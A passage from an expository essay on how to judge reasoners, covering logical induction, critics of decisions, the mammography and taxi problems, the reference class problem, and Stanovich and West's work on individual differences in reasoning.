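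But the guarantee only covers the long run. A reasoner could set absurd prices for the first million days and still meet the criterion, as long as no trader's possible profit grows without limit. In the online discussion *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, a critic who gives his name as Rob compares the algorithm to solving an equation by trying all fractions in an arbitrary order, which eventually gets as close to the solution as we like but which nobody would call a good method. He adds that if we stopped the algorithm from adding traders after some enormous number, the guarantee would disappear but nothing we saw in our lifetimes would change.

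One reply is that half of theoretical computer science also concerns the long run, and that an algorithm with a limited list of traders still could not be exploited by those on the list. That is a reasonable defence of logical induction as mathematics, but another participant points out that no program can calculate how long to wait before the credences are accurate to within a given margin. Such a program would let us separate all provable statements from all disprovable ones, which no algorithm can do. So we can't use the criterion to judge whether to trust a reasoner's credences today. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the criterion also gives no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources could achieve.

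### Critics of decisions

Garrabrant's traders criticise credences. Oesterheld and colleagues want a similar standard for choices. Their agent faces a series of decisions, and each time it picks an option and estimates the reward. Its critics are *hypotheses*, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it gets.
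2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tried its advice and found that it doesn't keep its promises. The total shortfall in those trials has to grow without limit.

Suppose that in each round the agent can either take a sure amount or bet on a distant binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises exactly that. It always keeps this promise, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least the sure amount. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, this hypothesis does better than it promised, so the estimate must also be at least 0.49. The agent can't overestimate in the long run, so it has to earn these amounts. It can do so only by betting when the sure amount is below about a half and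 taking the sure amount otherwise.

The agent can choose among hypotheses by holding an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, and the highest bidder picks the option, pays its bid and keeps the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but each gets a small allowance so it can try again from time to time. In the earlier example where regret was misleading, this agent learns to take the safe option almost every time, because the hypothesis that promises 0.5 for that option always earns back its bid.

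An agent that satisfies all the hypotheses computable within some time limit needs more time than the limit allows. Otherwise, one of the hypotheses could run a copy of the agent, recommend an option that the agent will not take, and promise the maximum reward. The agent would never follow this recommendation, so it could never show that the promise was false.

Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal program may be impossible to find in practice, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues explain how to build their agent. However, their agent is sure to do well only in the long run. It also considers only the immediate reward of each choice, so a hypothesis might lead it to make a decision that ruins all its later ones.

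### Whether passing every critic is enough

A verdict is absolute in the weakest sense if it doesn't depend on which other reasoners exist. Efficiency relative to people isn't absolute even in this sense, because the verdict can change when people learn new strategies, as it did when they learned to beat KataGo. The logical induction criterion meets this standard because the class of polynomial-time traders is defined mathematically and already includes strategies nobody has thought of, so discovering one of them can't overturn the verdict.

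But the verdict still depends on which class of traders we choose. Garrabrant and colleagues use polynomial time partly because it is mathematically convenient, and they say that a stricter limit on traders would give a "dumber" reasoner that runs faster. A trader outside the class can exploit a reasoner that meets the criterion. Suppose the reasoner keeps selling bets on remote digits of π, each priced at 10 cents and paying $1 if the digit is a 7. A trader with enough computing power could work out each digit beforehand, buy only the winning bets, and make 90 cents on each.

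We can't avoid this by including every computable critic, because no computable reasoner could satisfy them all. If we include only critics that run within a time limit, we can always raise the limit and look for a reasoner that satisfies the larger class, so, as in the number-naming game, every choice leaves room for a better one. The most we can usually say of a reasoner is that a particular class of critics can't improve on it. Draughts is an exception because the proof covers every possible opponent, so a program that follows it can never lose.

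The weaker description is often enough. Someone deciding whether to overrule a chess program only needs to know whether she can spot its mistakes, not whether a perfect player could. She can find out by recording her objections and checking how often following them would have led to a better result.

A group of critics finding nothing wrong is harder to interpret, because they may all share a mistake, as Eddy's physicians did. One check is to plant known mistakes in the work and count how many the critics find. If they find nine out of ten and nothing else, that is fairly good evidence that the rest of the work contains few mistakes of that kind. This doesn't help with kinds of mistake that nobody has thought to plant, and KataGo's error with the ring of stones would have been one of these before 2022.

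## Why the verdicts differ, and how to choose a comparison class

The doctor who answered 20% did better than nearly all of Eddy's physicians, missed the right answer by 12 points, and may have done as well as anyone could in a few seconds. To see why these verdicts differ, we can compare her with two other doctors. One spent an hour on the same problem with a calculator and answered 8%. The other answered 75% after one second.

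### Ranking the three doctors

To rank the three doctors, we need some assumptions. For the peer standard, we compare how far each doctor's answer is from 7.8% with how far the answers of Eddy's hundred physicians were. For the ideal standard, we use only the doctor's distance from 7.8% and ignore time. For the feasibility standard, we add a penalty to that distance for each minute the doctor spent and call the total her loss. We also assume that all three have equally good brains and a calculator within reach, that the answer of 20% took ten seconds, and that any of them could have worked out 7.8% in ten minutes, which is about how long the successful students in Binder and colleagues' study needed.

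| Doctor | Peer standard | Ideal standard | Feasibility, if a minute costs 0.1 points | Feasibility, if a minute costs 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% after an hour | Ahead of at least 95 of 100 | 1st (0.2 points off) | 1st (loss of 6.2) | 3rd (loss of 120.2) |
| 20% after ten seconds | Ahead of at least 95 of 100 | 2nd (12.2 points off) | 2nd (loss of 12.2) | 1st (loss of 12.5) |
| 75% after one second | Among the 95 | 3rd (67.2 points off) | 3rd (loss of 67.2) | 2nd (loss of 67.2) |

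The order changes as the penalty for time rises. The doctor who said 20% does better than the one with the calculator when the penalty is more than about 0.2 points a minute, and the doctor who said 75% does better than her when it is more than about 1.1. The doctor with the calculator does badly in the last column because she took an hour over a ten-minute job. If she had stopped after ten minutes, her loss would have been about 20, which is better than the 67.2 of the doctor who said 75% but worse than the 12.5 of the doctor who said 20%. So when the penalty is 2 points a minute, a rough guess is the best of these methods, and the doctor who made one has nothing to correct.

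The peer standard can't distinguish 8% from 20%, because we don't know what Eddy's other five physicians said. It also can't reverse the ideal order here, because we ranked the physicians by their distance from the ideal answer. If the physicians had graded the three answers themselves, they would presumably have put 75% first.

### What we hold fixed

Much of the disagreement comes from what each standard treats as beyond the doctor's control. Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* shows how easily this can shift. Carr can truly say that she is physically able to grasp her ankles from a standing backbend, because her skeleton allows it and she would only need a few years of stretching, and also that she is physically unable to, because she would fall on her face if she tried it now. Similarly, the first doctor is able to use the method of picturing 1,000 women in the sense that her brain could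 carry it out, but unable to in the sense that nobody has taught her.

Holding more of a person's circumstances fixed usually lowers the standard they have to meet. In the table, we assumed that every doctor could do the ten-minute calculation. If we also hold the first doctor's training fixed, and she has never learned to combine the three figures, the calculation is no longer one of her options. Her guess is then the best she can do, even when she would lose almost nothing by taking more time.

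The ranking also depends on which tasks we count and how often each one comes up. Suppose the fast doctor's snap answers are 67.2 points off in cases like this one and exactly right in all others, while the first doctor's guesses are always 12.2 points off. The fast doctor is then more accurate on average as long as fewer than about 18% of her cases are like this one. A hospital that rarely screens for uncommon diseases might reasonably prefer her.

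The verdict also depends on the information each doctor starts with. If the third doctor knew something about the patient that justified a prior of about 26%, her 75% would be right and the ideal standard would put her first. In the problem, we know only that 1% of women like the patient have cancer, but with a real patient we would have to decide what "women like her" means.

### The reference class problem

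Suppose that 1% of women the patient's age have breast cancer, but 2% of those with an affected sister do, and the patient has one. Using 2% as the prior instead of 1%, Bayes' theorem puts her probability of cancer after a positive test at about 14.5% instead of 7.8%. She also belongs to many smaller groups, such as women with an affected sister and no children, and each may have a different rate. The smallest group contains only her, and its rate is either 0% or 100%. The problem of choosing among these groups is called the *reference class problem*.

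Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of this problem affect all the main interpretations of probability, although philosophers usually regard it as a problem only for people who define probability as frequency. If probabilities are degrees of belief, a doctor may say that her prior is simply her own opinion, but she still has to decide whether to base it on the 1% or the 2%. So even the ideal standard, which was supposed to need no comparison with anyone, involves choosing a class of patients.

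Choosing a comparison class for the doctor herself is a similar problem. We could rank her among all doctors, among general practitioners, or among general practitioners at the end of a night shift. A narrower class accounts for more of her situation, but we learn less from her rank about how well she did. If the class contains only her, she is both the best and the worst in it however well she did.

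Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, argue that statistical methods can greatly reduce the reference class problem when we make many predictions at once, although they can't solve it for an individual. For example, if two hospitals use different reference classes and so give the same thousands of women different probabilities of cancer, researchers can follow those women and count how many develop it. At least one hospital's figures will be wrong on average, and that hospital can correct them. But if the hospitals disagree about only one woman, learning whether she has cancer won't show which probability was right.

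### Normative, descriptive and prescriptive models

Psychologists who study decisions separate the standards by distinguishing three kinds of model. A *normative* model describes how someone without human limitations would reason. A *descriptive* model describes how people do reason. A *prescriptive* model describes how people should reason, given the limits of their minds and their situation. Jonathan Baron used this distinction in *Rationality and Intelligence* (1985), and David Bell, Howard Raiffa and Amos Tversky edited a collection about it, *Decision Making* (1988).

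For the mammography problem, the normative answer is 7.8%, while most physicians say 70% to 80%, which is the descriptive finding. A sensible prescription is to picture 1,000 women and count. The normative model is an ideal standard, and the prescriptive model is a feasibility standard. We need a descriptive model to know how a person compares with their peers, but it isn't a standard.

In *Who Is Rational?* (1999), Keith Stanovich sorted researchers by how they explain the gap between normative models and what people do:

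- *Panglossians*, whom he named after the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*, think that people reason as they should. Apparent errors are passing slips, or the experimenter has used the wrong norm, or people have sensibly understood the question in a different way.
- *Apologists* accept the norm but say that people lack the computing power to follow it. The philosopher Stephen Stich wrote that it would be perverse to criticise people for not using a method that needs "a brain the size of a blimp".
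- *Meliorists* think that people could reason much better than they do, and that education should help them.

Cohen, a Panglossian, argued that ordinary people's competence can't be irrational. His opponents complained that such a position can explain away any error. In 1981 Daniel Kahneman joked that Panglossians recognised only two kinds of error, "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists".

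### What individual differences show

Stanovich and West looked for evidence to decide between these camps by studying who gave the less common answers to each problem. Earlier researchers had mostly studied the most common answer.

Scores on several very different reasoning tasks had correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40. The philosopher David Hitchcock (2000), reviewing Stanovich's book, notes one exception, a pair of tasks on statistical reasoning and evaluating arguments. Passing slips alone clearly can't explain this pattern, because if errors were only slips, someone who made one on one task would be no more likely than anyone else to make one on another.

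Stanovich and West tested the Apologists' explanation by comparing students' answers with their scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test they used to measure cognitive ability. If people fail because they lack computing power, abler students should do better. On many tasks they did, but on each of these tasks some students with below-average SAT scores also gave the normative answer. Few of the students who failed can therefore have been incapable of it. *What intelligence tests miss*, a British Psychological Society article, puts the usual correlation between intelligence and tasks of this kind at 0.20 to 0.35. Differences in intelligence would then account for only about 4% to 12% of the variation in scores on these tasks.

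These are some of Stanovich and West's results:

| Problem | Answer counted as correct | How ability was related to it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an argument is valid when its conclusion is misleading | The logical one | Abler students did better (correlations of 0.47 and 0.41) |
| Linda the bank teller | "Bank teller" is at least as probable as "feminist bank teller" | The 29 who were right scored 82 SAT points higher than the 121 who were wrong |
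| Choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule | The cards that could show the rule to be false | The 17 who were right scored 83 points higher than the 197 who were wrong |
| Judging one's own accuracy | Confidence that matches it | Almost no relation |
| A test for AIDS | Just under 2% | Students who said over 90% were abler than those who said under 10% |
| A witness who identifies a taxi | 41% | Students who said over 70% were abler than those who said 30% to 70% |

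In the usual version of the card problem, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the four cards show A, D, 3 and 7. The rule is that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct choice is to turn over the A and the 7, because an A behind the 7 would break the rule, but the most common choice is the A and the 3. The figures in the table come from a version about travel. When the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 21, 143 of 215 students chose correctly, and they scored only 36 points higher than the rest.

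Ability is also a poor guide to bias in favour of one's own opinions. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013), in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, report that intelligent people show this bias nearly as much as everyone else.

### Whether ability can identify the right norm

Stanovich and West also used their results to argue about which norms are correct. They relied on a principle from a 1974 paper by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who wrote that "the deeper the understanding of the axiom, the greater the readiness to accept it". If people who understand a problem better tend to give a particular answer, that is some evidence that the answer is right. On the Linda problem and the card problem, the evidence favours the psychologists over their Panglossian critics. Some of those critics had used the same argument to defend a common answer, on the ground that intelligent people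 gave it as often as anyone else.

The AIDS problem is a good check on the principle because we can count the cases. One person in 1,000 has the disease, and the test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people chosen at random, one sick person and about 50 healthy ones will test positive, so the probability that someone with a positive result is sick is about 1 in 51. Yet the students who said over 90% were more able than those who said under 10%. If the answer given by more able people were always the right one, nearly all of the 51 would have to be sick.

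One explanation is that Stanovich and West counted any answer below 10% as Bayesian, so a student who merely repeated the base rate of 0.1% or the false-positive rate of 5% would have qualified. They suspected something similar, since the students in this group relied less than others on statistics in other problems. Okasha (2001), in *Bayes, Levi, and the taxicabs*, objects more generally that a student's answer to such a problem doesn't show how the student reasoned. Hitchcock accepts much of Stanovich's case against the Panglossians, but finds that the book doesn't satisfactorily explain why better reasoners should ignore such base rates.

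The presentation of the problem matters too. In another experiment, Stanovich and West asked students which facts a doctor would need to decide whether a patient with a red rash had an invented disease called Digirosa. Only 41.5% wanted to know how common the disease was. The share was 43% among the 35 students with the lowest SAT scores and 31% among the 35 with the highest. But when another problem began by giving the same students only a base rate of 25%, 85% answered 25%, and those who didn't had lower SAT scores. By Stanovich and West's principle, the Digirosa problem would count slightly against using base rates and the other problem would count in favour.

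In the taxi problem, the norm itself is open to dispute. A taxi hits someone at night and drives off. In this city, 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the taxi was blue. Bayes' theorem gives a 41% chance that it was blue, if that chance was 15% before the witness spoke. The philosopher Isaac Levi rejected this answer because the share of blue taxis in the city needn't be their share among taxis that have accidents, which is the reference class problem again. Stanovich and West describe critics who reject a norm as trying to close the gap between norms and behaviour, but Okasha replies that Levi had no such aim and would have made the same objection if everyone had answered 41%.

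Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, doubts that anyone has successfully used the principle to choose between norms, and points out that people can understand a rule without accepting it. When Stanovich and West explained the Bayesian solutions to the AIDS and taxi problems, few students moved towards them. For the AIDS problem, this shows only that the explanation didn't convince the students, since the count of 51 people is right whether or not they accept it. The answers of able people can be useful evidence when we have no independent way to check a solution, but we shouldn't prefer them to such a check when we have one.

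### Choosing a class for a purpose

Once the norm is settled, we still have to decide whether to compare the three doctors with it, with each other, or with what each could have done. One view is that the choice depends on why we are judging them. A patient choosing a doctor wants an accurate answer before she has to act, and whether the doctor found it easy doesn't matter to her. She should go to the doctor with the calculator if she can wait, and to the one who says 20% in an emergency. She needs to compare only the doctors she can reach, so the peer standard suits her, as long as she ranks them by accuracy.

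The prescriptive model is the right one for a teacher advising the doctors, because the teacher has to consider methods they could learn. Someone who wants to know how much the doctors could improve needs distances as well as ranks. Nearly all of Eddy's physicians gave similar answers, so a doctor who said 75% would have looked ordinary among them but could still have improved by 67 percentage points.

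When we decide whether to blame someone, we usually consider what they could have done. The doctor who said 75% has a better excuse if she had only a second than if she had ten free minutes. Carr notes that we make these allowances more readily for actions than for beliefs. Jeff Bezos may have a duty to give $123 billion to charity that the rest of us don't have, because we can't. But we call a conspiracy theorist irrational even if his mind is so prone to suspicion that he can't help it. Carr again appeals to our need to trust what other people tell us. Criticism would hardly serve that need if we had to study each person's psychology first. The conspiracy theorist may therefore deserve no blame, although we have good reason not to rely on him.

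David Thorstad's *Inquiry under bounds* (2024) distinguishes *substantive* rationality, which concerns what someone should believe, prefer or intend, from *procedural* rationality, which concerns how she should work that out. The first doctor's belief can therefore be wrong given her evidence even though her decision to guess was sensible. These verdicts don't conflict, because one is about her credence and the other is about how she used her time.

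Thorstad treats inquiry as an activity like any other, so on his view the right way to inquire is the one that does the most good. *Inquiry under bounds* adds that a theory for limited reasoners should tell them how to weigh one use of their resources against another, and should normally have them think longer when more is at stake. In the biopsy example, a biopsy means a loss of 1 unit of utility and a missed cancer a loss of 10. At the correct credence, waiting has an expected loss of 0.78 units. The doctor whose credence is 20% performs the biopsy instead, so her error loses 0.22 units. Ten more minutes of work would have been worthwhile only if her other patients lost less than 0.22 units as a result. If a missed cancer meant a loss of 20 units, she should perform the biopsy at either credence, so the extra accuracy would have no value.

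She couldn't have done this calculation beforehand, because it uses the answer she was trying to find. She would have had to judge from experience how often more thought changes what she does. Knowing the purpose doesn't always settle the comparison class. If we are deciding whether to blame her, for example, we still have to say whether her tiredness counts as an excuse or something she should have prevented.

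### Whether this makes rationality too cheap

If we can choose the comparison class freely, we can make anyone look like a good reasoner. The doctor who said 75% might be the most accurate of all the doctors who answered within a second, and if she isn't, we can narrow the class to those who were also hungry. A critic can fairly ask whether we can still say that some people reason badly.

The philosopher John Broome described a similar trick with preferences. Suppose someone chooses bet A over bet B, but prefers B to £10 and £10 to A. These preferences are circular, which the usual theory of rational choice forbids. But the circle disappears if we count getting A after turning down B as a different outcome from simply getting A. We could excuse any inconsistency this way, so Broome argued that we also need principles about which differences it is reasonable to care about.

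Stating the comparison class partly solves the problem. "She is rational" is hard to test, but "she is the most accurate of the doctors who answered within a second" is false if one of the others gave the more accurate answer of 1%. The longer statement also shows how little the doctor's defender is claiming, so a patient who hears it will know to ask someone else.

A defender could still choose whichever class gives the best verdict after seeing the results. To prevent this, we can choose the class before we know the results, for a reason connected with our purpose. We can also ask whether the defender would have chosen the same class if the results had been different. If the fast doctor had said 8%, nobody would have insisted on comparing her only with people who answered within a second. Stanovich and West make a similar complaint about Panglossians, who find fault with a psychologist's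 norm when most people fail the test but never when most pass it.
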